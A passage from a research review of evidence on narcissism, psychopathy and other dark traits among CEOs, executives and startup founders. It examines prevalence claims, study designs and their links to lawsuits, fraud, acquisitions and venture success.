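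The narcissism ratings correlated at 0.54 with the number of lawsuits and at 0.44 with their average length. With only 32 companies, the first correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.24 and 0.75. Larger companies attract more lawsuits, and in this sample their CEOs were also rated more narcissistic, so O'Reilly and colleagues controlled for company size, CEO tenure and type of product. After these controls, each extra point on the seven-point narcissism scale was associated with about 65 percent more lawsuits, though the published standard error implies a range from about 7 to 154 percent. Each point was also associated with lawsuits lasting five to seven months longer, depending on the regression.

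Employees may have been judging something broader than narcissism. Their narcissism ratings correlated at −0.83 with their ratings of the CEO's agreeableness, and O'Reilly and colleagues concede that this kind of measure may emphasise disagreeableness and anger. Employees who had read about the company's court cases for two years might also have been more likely to call its CEO arrogant.

In two experiments, O'Reilly and colleagues asked people recruited online to play a CEO deciding whether to launch a product or settle a lawsuit. Some participants were told that the risk of being sued, or of losing in court, was 20 percent, and others that it was 80 percent. Part of their payment depended on the outcome. The stated risk had less influence on narcissistic participants' decisions about settling, and they were also less willing to take expert advice. This is a plausible reason why lawsuits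 last longer under narcissistic CEOs, though the participants' bonuses were small compared with a real company's legal bill.

### Stock options and private lives

Finance researchers have inferred CEOs' psychology from their personal investments. A stock option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price until it expires. Suppose a CEO can buy at $10 and the shares now trade at $20. The CEO's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious CEO would exercise the option, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. In their best-known measure, Malmendier and Tate classified CEOs as overconfident if they had held an option into its final year even though the share price was at least 40 percent above the option's fixed price.

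In a 2008 study, overconfident CEOs had 65 percent higher odds of making an acquisition than other CEOs. If another CEO had a 10 percent chance in a given year, an overconfident CEO's chance would be about 15 percent. Share prices also fell further when overconfident CEOs announced a merger, by 0.9 percent compared with 0.12 percent for other CEOs, so investors apparently thought less of their deals.

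The measure is useful because the CEO's own money is at stake and the communications department can't alter it. But a CEO might also keep an option because of inside knowledge, a taste for risk or a wish to reassure investors. Chatterjee and Hambrick object to the word "overconfidence" altogether, because an observer can't judge someone's confidence in a decision to be excessive without knowing its true odds of success.

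Overconfident CEOs are also more likely to be sued. Inverse's *Overconfident CEOs are more likely to get sued, study says* describes research on 1,500 companies and 1,400 shareholder class actions between 1996 and 2012. The finding resembles the one for narcissism, but overconfident people can mislead shareholders without meaning to, because they believe their own forecasts.

A few researchers have looked at what executives do outside work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) found that CEOs and CFOs with a record of legal infractions, from traffic offences to more serious crimes, were more likely to commit accounting fraud. A CEO's ownership of luxury goods such as expensive cars, boats and houses did not predict fraud by the CEO, but it did predict fraud by other insiders and looser financial controls. In *Bank CEO Materialism*, Bushman, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2017) found that banks whose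 CEOs owned such luxuries had weaker risk management and a greater risk of extreme losses.

Cain and McKeon (2016) used private pilot's licences as a sign that a CEO enjoys risk. Pilots' companies had more volatile share prices, and they traced the extra risk to borrowing and acquisitions. We can learn little from a pilot's licence about how someone treats other people, so this is evidence only about risk tolerance. A legal record is more relevant to the abuse of power because it shows a readiness to break rules. Infractions from before the person became CEO also can't be a result of the company's success, unlike a large portrait or house.

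### Three problems with the designs

Companies often choose a CEO with a strategy in mind. A board that has already decided to grow through acquisitions may look for a bold dealmaker. In that case, the company would have made many of the same acquisitions under someone else. Daniel Mack, a co-author of the study of manufacturers, told Jones that organisations often appoint leaders for their ability to "enact change or execute certain strategies".

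Being hired from outside was the only circumstance that predicted the narcissism score in Chatterjee and Hambrick's 2011 sample. That link may reflect this kind of matching, because boards often hire an outsider when they want a change. Controlling for outside hiring did not alter the main results, but company accounts do not show what the board wanted. Comparing successive executives at one company, as Ham and colleagues did, has a similar weakness, because a company may change its plans when it changes executives.

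Founders are a partial exception, since no board hired them to carry out a strategy. O'Reilly and colleagues found that founders' companies did not face more or longer lawsuits than others, but with only 32 companies, they could have detected only a large difference.

Success can also inflate the scores, as Koch-Bayram and Biemann's simulation suggested. Chatterjee and Hambrick studied only acquisitions made after the scoring years, so the acquisitions can't have caused the scores. But a company that does well in those years may print a larger portrait of its CEO and also have more money to buy other companies. Company performance may also affect how employees rate a CEO, although O'Reilly and colleagues' results changed little when they controlled for three measures of it.

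Researchers also know only about the fraud that somebody caught. Suppose 10 percent of CEOs commit fraud, whether or not they are narcissistic. If regulators catch 40 percent of the narcissists who do, because they are often in the news, and 20 percent of the others, the records will show fraud by 4 percent of narcissists and 2 percent of everyone else. Narcissists would then look twice as likely to commit fraud, even though the true rates are the same. The bias could also run the other way, if narcissists are better at charming auditors or intimidating staff who might report them.

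### Which findings hold up

The link between CEO narcissism and acquisitions has the most support. Studies have found it using the original index, a four-indicator version in manufacturing, and signature size. CEOs with large signatures spend more on acquisitions and research, though not on capital equipment. Overconfident and extraverted CEOs also make more acquisitions, so bold, self-assured CEOs probably do buy more companies, but it is less certain that narcissism is the reason.

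The evidence is next strongest for misleading accounts, where studies using the 15-indicator score and studies using signatures both support a link, although the better study is about CFOs. The evidence linking narcissism to lawsuits comes mainly from 32 companies. Whether narcissistic CEOs take more risk overall seems to depend on the industry, the pay and the board. Their effect on profit depends on the measure used. The 2007 study found no average difference, companies whose CEOs had large signatures earned lower profits, and in Rijsenbilt's data results were best at middling levels of narcissism.

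### The distance from fraud to a power grab

Accounting fraud is a serious abuse of power, but it is very different from seizing a government. An executive who inflates profits already has authority over the accounts, needs at most a few accomplices and is usually trying to protect a job, a bonus or a reputation. Someone attempting a power grab would be taking authority they had never held, against resistance from courts, officials and perhaps armed forces. Lawsuits are even less comparable to a power grab, since the companies in O'Reilly and colleagues' sample averaged about four each and some of the claims may have had no merit.

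The scores in these studies are also a weak measure of callousness, which matters more for a power grab than vanity does. Ham and colleagues came closest to measuring it, because the link between signatures and lying in their experiment came mainly from the parts of the NPI about exploiting other people and having authority over them. But their participants were only lying to a partner about a sum of money.

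## Tests and personnel records: how common dark traits are among executives

Company records can show how narcissistic CEOs differ from other CEOs, but to learn whether executives are more narcissistic or callous than other people, researchers have to test both groups in the same way. They have done this most often for psychopathy, and journalists have turned the results into claims that 4 percent of bosses, or one in five, are psychopaths.

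### Where the 4 percent comes from

Robert Hare, who developed the Psychopathy Checklist, told a police meeting in 2002, "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." He was answering a question from an audience member who turned out to be a journalist, and international media repeated the remark within days.

Eight years later, in *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Babiak, Neumann and Hare reported checklist scores for 203 managers and professionals at seven companies in the United States. The companies had picked these people for management training, and Babiak was a consultant to all seven. He interviewed each person, watched them at work, spoke to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and read their personnel files. He left out two items that did not apply, on breaching conditional release and committing many kinds of crime, and scaled up the scores from the other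 18. This was far more thorough than a questionnaire, but Babiak was the only rater and the sample was not random.

Eight of the 203, or 3.9 percent, reached the usual 30-point threshold for psychopathy. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7.6 percent. Four in five scored between 0 and 3 points, and the average was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders.

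Babiak and colleagues then converted the scores to the scale of a shorter checklist that other researchers had used with the American public. The average executive scored slightly lower than the average member of the public (2.2 compared with 2.7, out of 24). But 5.9 percent of the executives scored at least 13, which some researchers treat as a sign of possible psychopathy. This was about five times the rate among the public, 1.2 percent.

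Only 21 of the 203 people were CEOs, presidents or division presidents, so the 4 percent is not an estimate for CEOs. Scores had almost no correlation with rank (0.02). Nine people scored 25 or more. The study gives the positions of seven of them, and none was a CEO or president.

### One in five

The larger figure comes from a survey by the forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom. The Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says* reported in 2016 that 21 percent of 261 professionals in supply chain management had "clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits". The survey sampled purchasing and supply specialists rather than CEOs, but one of the headlines that followed, quoted by Iowa State University (2018), was "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath,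 study finds."

In September 2016, Fritzon and Brooks published a review article suggesting that as many as one in five executives had the hallmarks of a psychopath. According to Retraction Watch (2018), the journal retracted it in June 2017 after another university complained that some sentences resembled a passage in a thesis by one of its doctoral students. Fritzon had examined that thesis, and said she had paraphrased it by mistake, thinking the pages were from Brooks's draft. The complaint concerned copied wording, not the survey data, so the retraction is not evidence against the survey's 21 percent figure. The survey appeared in 2017 in *Problem personalities in the workplace*, a chapter on a screening questionnaire that the researchers were developing and hoped companies would use.

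The threshold is a better reason for doubt. The researchers used a questionnaire, the revised Psychopathic Personality Inventory, and counted everyone with a T score of 65 or more. T scores set the average of a reference group at 50 and its standard deviation at 10, so 65 is one and a half standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7 percent of the reference group would also score that high. The supply chain professionals were therefore about three times as likely as the reference group to do so. The press release instead compared the 21 percent with a figure of one in 100 for the general community, which made the professionals look 21 times as likely.

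Croom later gave a lower figure. Big Think quotes him as writing in 2021 that 12 percent of "corporate senior leadership" displays a range of psychopathic traits.

### Why the instruments disagree

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. The original researchers classified between 0 and 21 percent of each sample as psychopaths.

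| Group or instrument | Share classified as psychopaths | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Psychopathy Checklist, any version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

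The 12.9 percent figure gives the popular claims less independent support than it appears to, because it comes from only three samples with 668 people in total. Two of them are Babiak's 203 managers and the 261 supply chain professionals. The third is the staff of an Australian advertising agency, nearly half of them in low-level jobs. After allowing for the type of instrument, Sanz-García and colleagues still found higher rates in organisations, but they advise caution because there were so few samples.

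Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide who counts as psychopathic. The checklist's threshold stays the same however many people reach it. A T score compares people with a reference group, so almost by definition, about 6.7 percent of that group will pass a threshold of 65 and 2.3 percent will pass a threshold of 70. In two of the student samples, researchers counted anyone who gave high answers to at least eight of 16 statements. Other teams used statistical software to sort participants into clusters and labeled everyone in the most psychopathic cluster a psychopath.

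The tests also measure different things. A criminal record raises a score on the checklist, and few executives have one. Fearlessness and social confidence raise scores on the questionnaire used with the supply chain professionals, so a bold, persuasive manager can score fairly high without being callous. A trained rater with access to files may also reach a different conclusion from a person describing themselves.

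In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) applied six definitions of psychopathy to the answers of the same 682 people and found low rates under all six. This suggests that some of the highest published rates depend on lenient thresholds or unusual samples.

Sex makes some difference too. About 78 percent of Babiak's sample were men. At the table's rates for men and women, a group with that mix would have about a quarter more psychopaths than one that was half men, even if executives were no different from other people of the same sex.

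Sanz-García and colleagues also describe two large online surveys, but leave them out of their estimate because the surveys measured average traits and did not classify anyone as a psychopath. Dutton (2012) gave a psychopathy questionnaire to 5,400 people and asked for their occupation. CEOs were among the ten highest-scoring occupations in Britain, together with lawyers, surgeons, priests, chefs and civil servants. Lilienfeld and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 3,300 people and found that managers scored higher than non-managers. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and anyone who runs a very small company can call themselves a CEO.

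The comparison is harder for narcissism. *What is malevolence?* estimates that at least 2 percent of the general population has narcissistic personality disorder. But executives can be very narcissistic without having the disorder, and research on narcissism in managers is mostly about who rises to leadership and how well they lead, not how many exceed a threshold for narcissism.

### Do dark traits help people rise?

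Psychologists distinguish between leadership emergence, which is whether other people see someone as a leader, and leadership effectiveness, which is how well that person leads. In a typical study of emergence, researchers put students who barely know one another in a group without a leader, give them a topic to discuss and ask afterwards who led.

Grijalva and colleagues pooled 18 samples, totaling 3,131 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership emergence, which is the degree to which others see a person as a leader. That figure is corrected for random measurement error; the uncorrected correlation was 0.12. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the upper half on narcissism has about a 55 percent chance of being in the upper half on emergence. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had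 known the person longer, although the confidence intervals overlap. Two-thirds of the samples consisted of undergraduates. Among working adults, the correlation was 0.12.

Extraversion seems to explain the link between narcissism and leadership emergence. It correlated at 0.55 with narcissism and at 0.33 with emergence. These figures imply that among equally extraverted people, the correlation between narcissism and emergence would be about −0.03, or practically zero. Groups apparently choose outgoing, assertive people, and many narcissists are both. This preference can still do harm, because a company that promotes extraverts will end up with more narcissists even if nobody there admires narcissism.

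Narcissists who become leaders are on average neither better nor worse at it. Across 32 samples of employed adults, the correlation with effectiveness was 0.03. The result depended on who judged:

| Who rated the leader's effectiveness | Corrected correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|
| The leader | 0.29 |
| Subordinates | 0.12 |
| Supervisors | 0.04 |
| Peers | 0.02 |

Grijalva and colleagues also found signs that the best leaders score in the middle of the narcissism scale. An average correlation near zero can hide this pattern, because the benefits of moderate narcissism and the harms of extreme narcissism cancel out.

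The results for psychopathy are similar. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples. They describe a weak positive correlation with emergence as a leader and a weak negative one with effectiveness. Psychopathic leaders did moderately worse on transformational leadership, which involves inspiring followers and attending to their needs. Credé told Iowa State University that people with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that there was no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths.

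These averages combine men and women, whose results differ. In men, psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with both leadership emergence and effectiveness. In women, they had almost no relationship with emergence and a negative one with effectiveness. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, interpret this as a double standard in which men are sometimes rewarded for behaviour that women are punished for. Since most CEOs are men, the figures for men are more relevant here.

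Landay and Harms also suggest that there may be an ideal level of psychopathic tendencies for a leader, because boldness helps people make hard decisions while recklessness and nastiness do damage. If so, a total score is a poor guide to the risk a person poses, because a fearless but decent manager could score the same as a timid but cruel one.

Other studies have also found that dark traits do not make people better at their jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 245 samples and found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy consistently did somewhat worse work. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer analysis that links psychopathic traits to lower task performance and more behaviour that harms the employer.

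In Babiak's study, managers with higher checklist scores had worse performance appraisals (a correlation of −0.41), and colleagues rated them much lower as team players (−0.71). If companies promoted people strictly on performance, these traits should therefore become rarer towards the top. But a high score was neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, since it predicted neither rank nor whether companies regarded a manager as having high potential. Babiak and colleagues believe that high scorers present themselves well enough to make up for poor results. The data fit that explanation, as high scorers also got better ratings for communication (0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30).

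### Who says the leader is destructive?

*Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), from Virginia Tech, pooled 24 samples with 5,498 people and found a much stronger correlation. The corrected correlation between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership was 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.58. Destructive leadership includes abusive supervision, such as ridiculing or threatening subordinates. By the same interpretation as before, a leader in the upper half on narcissism would have about a 65 percent chance of being in the upper half on destructive behaviour.

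This would be stronger evidence linking personality to abuse of power if the ratings were independent. In some of the studies, the same followers rated both the leader's narcissism and behaviour, and these studies found a stronger relationship than the others. An employee whose boss has just humiliated them is likely to rate the boss as arrogant as well as abusive, however the boss treats other people. Psychologists call this halo error. The correlation is therefore probably lower than 0.44 when different people rate the leader's narcissism and behaviour, though the analysis still supports a positive one.

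Across 19 samples, more narcissistic followers reported slightly more destructive leadership (a correlation of 0.13). They may take offence more easily or quarrel more with their bosses.

The same difficulty partly explains why these results differ from those on effectiveness. Narcissists rate themselves as good leaders, and people who resent a leader rate that leader as narcissistic. In the most informative design, the leader or a trained assessor would provide the narcissism score, and several subordinates who had not seen the score would describe the leader's behaviour.

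### Tests taken before anyone was a CEO

Executives can refuse to answer a researcher's questionnaire, but Swedish military records largely avoid this problem because service was compulsory for men and the army tested nearly all of them at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with company registers from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had run a company by then. Because the tests came first, a successful career could not have inflated the scores.

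The army measured height and cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed each conscript to assess what economists call noncognitive ability. Men got higher marks if they took responsibility, showed initiative, and were independent, outgoing, persistent and emotionally stable. Wanting to serve did not raise a man's mark.

The median CEO of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 92 percent of all men in the interview and 83 percent in cognitive ability, and was taller than 74 percent. On the three traits combined, he ranked above 95 percent of men. But for every large-company CEO, more than 100 men in lower management had a better combination of these traits. CEOs of small companies differed much less from other men, and founders scored slightly lower than CEOs of companies outside family control.

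None of these tests measured narcissism, callousness or manipulation. An outgoing narcissist may have impressed the psychologist, while an impulsive one would presumably have lost marks for instability. The study therefore can't show how common dark traits are among CEOs. It does show that future CEOs already differed from other men at 18 in ordinary qualities such as persistence and calm, but these qualities leave most of the selection unexplained. The kind of personality profile that Landay and colleagues describe as weakly related to leadership would explain far less.

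Kaplan and Sorensen (2017), in *Are CEOs Different?*, used records from closer to the top. They studied more than 2,600 assessments of candidates for senior jobs, including CEO and chief financial officer. According to Lebowitz, in *Scientists say 4 characteristics could predict whether you'll become a CEO*, the assessors worked for a professional firm, interviewed each candidate for four hours and rated 30 characteristics. Kaplan and Sorensen reduced these to four dimensions:

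- general ability
- getting things done, as opposed to interpersonal skill
- charisma, as opposed to an analytical style
- strategic thinking, as opposed to day-to-day management

CEO candidates had more extreme scores than other candidates and differed clearly from candidates for chief financial officer. People with the typical profile of a CEO candidate were also more likely to become CEOs later, whatever job they were considered for at the time. *Top Executives Characteristics and Circumstance* (2011) reports from the same research that, among candidates for a given job, companies were more likely to hire those with greater interpersonal skill and general ability. The headline of Lebowitz's article, however, says that people skills are not among the predictors.

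A professional did the rating in these assessments, so they don't rely on a narcissist's flattering view of himself. Selection affects them more than the Swedish tests, because everyone assessed was already a candidate for a senior job. Charisma is also not a substitute measure of narcissism, since a warm, modest speaker and a skilled manipulator could both score high on it, and four hours may not be long enough for an interviewer to tell them apart.

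### Politicians as a comparison

Politicians also compete for power. In six surveys around the German state elections of 2021 and 2022, 1,632 candidates completed a short self-report scale based on several dark traits, and their average score was moderate. Candidates who were younger, further to the right or ideologically more extreme scored higher.

The researchers had built the scale for people who fear embarrassment. They tried 73 statements on 123 city councillors, kept ten, and avoided statements so offensive that a politician would refuse to answer. Avoiding these presumably helped them get responses, but it also excluded the statements most likely to identify a very callous person. We can't compare the scores directly with those of the public on the D16 or of executives on the Psychopathy Checklist. Candidates with darker scores were less extraverted, whereas narcissists tend to be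 more extraverted, so the scale may miss the self-assured narcissism that other researchers have studied in CEOs.

### How large is the difference at the top?

A weak correlation can still produce a noticeable difference if selection is severe. Suppose a certain position goes only to the one person in 1,000 who ranks highest on leadership emergence. On a bell curve, these people would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on emergence. With the correlation of 0.16 from Grijalva and colleagues, they would average about 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on narcissism, so the typical leader would be more narcissistic than about 71 percent of people. With the correlation of 0.09 for longer acquaintance, the difference would be 0.3 standard deviations, and the typical leader would be more narcissistic than about 62 percent of people.

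This calculation probably gives too high a figure for most executives. It assumes that a correlation measured mainly in student discussion groups stays the same through decades of promotions, which also depend on results and reputation. A difference in narcissism of a third to half a standard deviation is plausible for people at the top, but nobody has measured it directly. The average difference in psychopathy is probably smaller, and in Babiak's sample it was slightly negative. There is better evidence for concern about the few people with very high psychopathy scores, who were more common among his managers than among the public.

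There is hardly any direct evidence on how common dark traits are among CEOs of very large companies. Kaplan and Sorensen write that there is "very little systematic evidence about what CEOs look like", even on ordinary characteristics. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study that applied the Psychopathy Checklist to six heads of large companies, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers. Courts had convicted five of the six. A study of executives chosen because their companies ended in scandal or collapse may help explain what went wrong there, but we can't use it to estimate how many of their peers have the same traits.

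## Surveys, experiments and social-media data on startup founders

Startup founders are easier to study than the heads of very large companies because there are many more of them and thousands post publicly on social media. Most of this research uses the Big Five, a widely accepted model that describes ordinary personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). Each trait covers several narrower ones, called facets. Agreeableness, for example, includes modesty, trust and sympathy.

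None of the Big Five traits directly measures narcissism or callousness. Low agreeableness comes closest, since some psychologists think it explains what the dark traits have in common. If founders were unusually ruthless, we would expect them to score low on agreeableness. If competition also favoured ruthlessness, disagreeable founders should do better than agreeable ones.

### Raising money and selling the company

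Freiberg and Matz (2023), in *Founder Personality and Entrepreneurial Outcomes*, studied 10,541 pairs of founders and startups. They trained a program on data from 65,598 Facebook users who had taken personality tests, then used it to estimate founders' traits from tweets they wrote in the two years before starting their companies. They used Crunchbase, a large directory of startups, to find out whether each company raised money, how much it raised in its first round and from how many investors, and whether it reached an "exit", meaning that another company bought it or it listed its shares on a stock exchange.

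Columbia Business School reports that openness and agreeableness were each associated with a 5 percent higher likelihood of raising a first round, but not with any later outcome. Neurotic founders did worse throughout. They raised about $90,000 less, attracted fewer investors and were 16 percent less likely to reach an exit. Conscientious founders raised about $170,000 more from fewer investors, but were 15 percent less likely to reach an exit. Extraversion had no significant relationship with any outcome.

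These figures appear to be for a difference of one standard deviation in the trait, since Columbia Business School's published chart of the results uses standardised scores. The differences are small. If 40 in every 100 average founders raise money, 42 in every 100 would do so among founders one standard deviation more agreeable. If 10 in every 100 funded startups reach an exit, the number would fall to about 8.4 for founders one standard deviation more neurotic.

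Freiberg and Matz found no relationship between founders' disagreeableness and exits. This is evidence against the school's suggestion that conscientious founders may do worse later because Silicon Valley rewards people who are "willing to win at all costs". If that willingness helped companies reach an exit, disagreeable founders should have had more exits. Conscientiousness also concerns order and diligence, and a ruthless person can have both.

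### How founders differ from employees

*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) also used tweets, but estimated all 30 facets of the Big Five with a commercial IBM service. It compared about 4,400 founders whose companies had raised more than $100,000 with 6,685 employees in 112 occupations that rarely produce founders, such as cashier, zoologist and detective.

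An earlier version of the paper, *The Science of Startups* (2023), lists each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column below converts d into the share of employees whom the average founder would outscore if both groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread.

| Facet | Cohen's d | Employees whom the average founder outscores |
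|---|---|---|
| Adventurousness | 0.92 | 82% |
| Activity level | 0.78 | 78% |
| Trust | 0.72 | 76% |
| Cooperation | 0.67 | 75% |
| Cautiousness | 0.50 | 69% |
| Assertiveness | 0.43 | 67% |
| Morality | 0.12 | 55% |
| Altruism | −0.04 | 48% |
| Excitement-seeking | −0.21 | 42% |
| Sympathy | −0.43 | 33% |
| Anger | −0.68 | 25% |
| Modesty | −0.79 | 21% |

These founders are low in modesty and sympathy, which fits the stereotype of the ruthless founder, but they are also trusting, cooperative and not prone to anger, and they hardly differ from employees in altruism. This profile is closer to the outgoing, self-promoting side of narcissism than to its antagonistic side, which matters more for predicting abuse of power. The founders also do not look like thrill-seekers, since they score higher than employees on cautiousness and lower on excitement-seeking.

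The gaps are unusually large. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* reports typical effect sizes of 0.2 to 0.5 between broad personality traits and entrepreneurial outcomes. The choice of comparison group probably explains some of the excess. A founder differs from a cashier or a zoologist in education, income and daily work, and would presumably differ less from a sales director. McCarthy and colleagues also required their founders to have raised money, so we cannot separate the traits of people who start companies from those of people investors back.

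A program correctly identified 77 percent of the founders and 88 percent of the employees from the facets alone. But across the 624 occupations that McCarthy and colleagues examined, an average of only 2.5 percent of people had held the title of founder or co-founder. In a group of 1,000 people with that share of founders, the program would flag 19 of the 25 founders and 117 of the 975 others, so only about one in seven people flagged would be a founder. McCarthy estimated, outside the study, that 8 percent of people worldwide may have traits that could make them successful founders, according to UNSW's *Founder personality could predict start-up success* (2023), which is about three times the average share who had held the title.

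McCarthy and colleagues counted a startup as successful if it had listed its shares, bought another company or sold itself to one. Of 21,187 startups, 3,442 (16 percent) had done so. Startups with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one, and some mixtures of personalities did better than others. Successful teams tended to score higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, but the researchers gave each team the highest score of any of its founders on each trait. The highest of three scores drawn at random from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Larger teams would therefore tend to score higher on every trait, and because they succeeded more often, successful teams would too, even if personality had no effect on success.

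### How much a founder's tweets reveal

Programs that infer personality from text are only moderately accurate. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated users' Big Five traits from their Facebook posts, and that these estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire scores. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits towards detecting psychological microtargeting*, a model trained for the purpose reached 0.33. Such rough estimates are a poor basis for judging an individual leader, but random errors largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of founders.

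McCarthy and colleagues measure accuracy differently, reporting an average error of less than 12.7 percent for people with more than 150 words of tweets. Readers can't easily tell from this figure how well the service distinguishes one person from another. If scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 16 points, for example, a program that ignored the tweets and gave everyone the average score would be off by only 12.8 points on average. McCarthy and colleagues also cite Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) as evidence that computers judge personality from social media about as well as a spouse does, but that study used the pages people had liked on Facebook rather than what they wrote.

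If the errors were random, the effects that Freiberg and Matz found would be underestimates, because random errors make real relationships look weaker. Systematic errors are a bigger concern. Founders, unlike cashiers, have work reasons to promote themselves on Twitter, where they advertise products, recruit staff and impress investors. A program may score a cheerful announcement of a product launch as a sign of high activity and low modesty, even though almost anyone in the founder's job would have written it.

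Success or failure can also change what a founder writes. McCarthy and colleagues argue that any effect must run from personality to success because adult personality is stable, but a founder's tweets can change while their personality stays the same. Fisch and Block, in *How does entrepreneurial failure change an entrepreneur's digital identity?*, used word-counting software to compare the tweets of 760 entrepreneurs before, during and after a business failure. After the failure, their tweets had a less positive tone and showed more signs of distress, but also more self-assurance and reflection. A program could easily score the gloomier tweets as neuroticism, and a researcher might then conclude that neurotic founders are more likely to fail.

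Freiberg and Matz largely avoid this problem by using only tweets from before the company existed, though success with an earlier company could still have influenced those tweets. Both teams also rely on Crunchbase, which is less likely to list failed companies, and on founders who are active on Twitter.

### Wanting to start a business and succeeding at it

Researchers studying dark traits in entrepreneurs often ask students about their plans. In *The Dark Triad and Nascent Entrepreneurship*, Hmieleski and Lerner (2016) surveyed 508 business undergraduates and 234 MBA students and found that more narcissistic students had stronger intentions to start a business. Among the students with the strongest intentions, all three dark traits were associated with "unproductive" motives, which broadly means hoping to profit without creating value for others. The traits differed in how they related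 to productive motives.

This is some evidence that people with dark traits want companies for worse reasons than other people do. But many students who plan to start a business never will. According to *Your Dark Side Can Motivate You to Start a Business*, people with strong dark traits are more confident in their abilities and view their future ventures more favourably. If so, some of the relationship between dark traits and the intention to start a business may reflect confidence.

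Research on the "entrepreneurial mindset" has a similar problem. PsyPost describes a study in which narcissism and, less strongly, psychopathy correlated with this mindset. If a mindset questionnaire includes questions about drive or self-belief, narcissists will tend to score high whether or not they could run a business.

In a 2021 review of research on dark traits and entrepreneurship, Brownell, McMullen and O'Boyle suggest that poise, persistence, charisma, confidence and willingness to take risks, which often accompany dark traits, help explain who is attracted to entrepreneurship and who does well at it. This only partly resembles Hmieleski and Lerner's finding, since confidence and charisma are not bad motives. It is closer to Grijalva and colleagues' finding that extraversion accounted for narcissists' advantage in leadership in general.

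Fewer researchers have studied founders who already run companies. Brownell, Quinn and Bolinger (2024) did so in two studies, reported in *The Triad Divided*. They found that new ventures performed best when the founder had a moderate level of Machiavellianism or psychopathy, and worse when the level was extreme, but that performance kept rising as the founder's narcissism increased.

In USC Marshall's *Is Being a Narcissist Good for Entrepreneurial Profitability and Growth?*, Brownell suggests that moderately manipulative or callous founders can control their worst behaviour, so they discourage quarrels and encourage their teams to share knowledge, while more extreme founders become openly aggressive and exploitative. Brownell thinks narcissists see the venture as part of themselves and so avoid abusing the team it depends on. Both explanations are interpretations of the results. Brownell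 also says that narcissism goes with poor performance in established firms, so a founder's narcissism could help a company when it has ten people but harm it once it has thousands.

Similarly, research on 52 new venture teams found that teams were more likely to survive if their lead founder was narcissistic and less likely to if the founder was psychopathic, apparently because of differences in burnout among team members. Neither result is secure, because the sample was so small. *The mediating role of entrepreneurial social identity* (2025) used data from a Hungarian survey of university students and also found that narcissism improved entrepreneurial performance, though students' businesses are presumably small.

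If these results are right, narcissism makes people more likely to want to start a company and makes the company more likely to do well. Psychopathy may also attract people to entrepreneurship, but extreme psychopathy seems to damage their ventures. We would then expect successful founders to be more narcissistic than the public but not much more callous. However, these studies cover ordinary young companies, and different traits may help founders of the few startups that become giants.

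The evidence on honesty is also mixed. In a survey of founders and non-founders, Clearer Thinking found that people who described themselves as honest had better startup outcomes, as did people who said they could "make something sound good, even if it's not". Someone can have both qualities. But dishonest people may also call themselves honest, so the survey cannot establish that honest founders do better.

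A questionnaire designed around success can make the gap between aspiring and successful founders look larger. In *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics*, successful founders scored between 0.83 and 1.77 standard deviations higher than corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs. But the scale was based on founders' own stories and interviews with experts, so it tested for characteristics that people already associate with success. The founders also answered after they had succeeded, so they may have overestimated how determined they had been earlier.

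### Risk, losses and optimism

The Economist's *Do startup founders have different personalities?* reports that founders tend to have a greater appetite for risk, at least if they started a business by choice and not for lack of a job. The results depend heavily on whether researchers ask people about risk or observe their behaviour.

For *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016) recruited 2,288 people in the Netherlands: 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees. Managers are a better comparison group for entrepreneurs than other employees are, because they also make business decisions and often earn similar incomes. The participants rated their own willingness to take risks, then chose between gambles with real money at stake.

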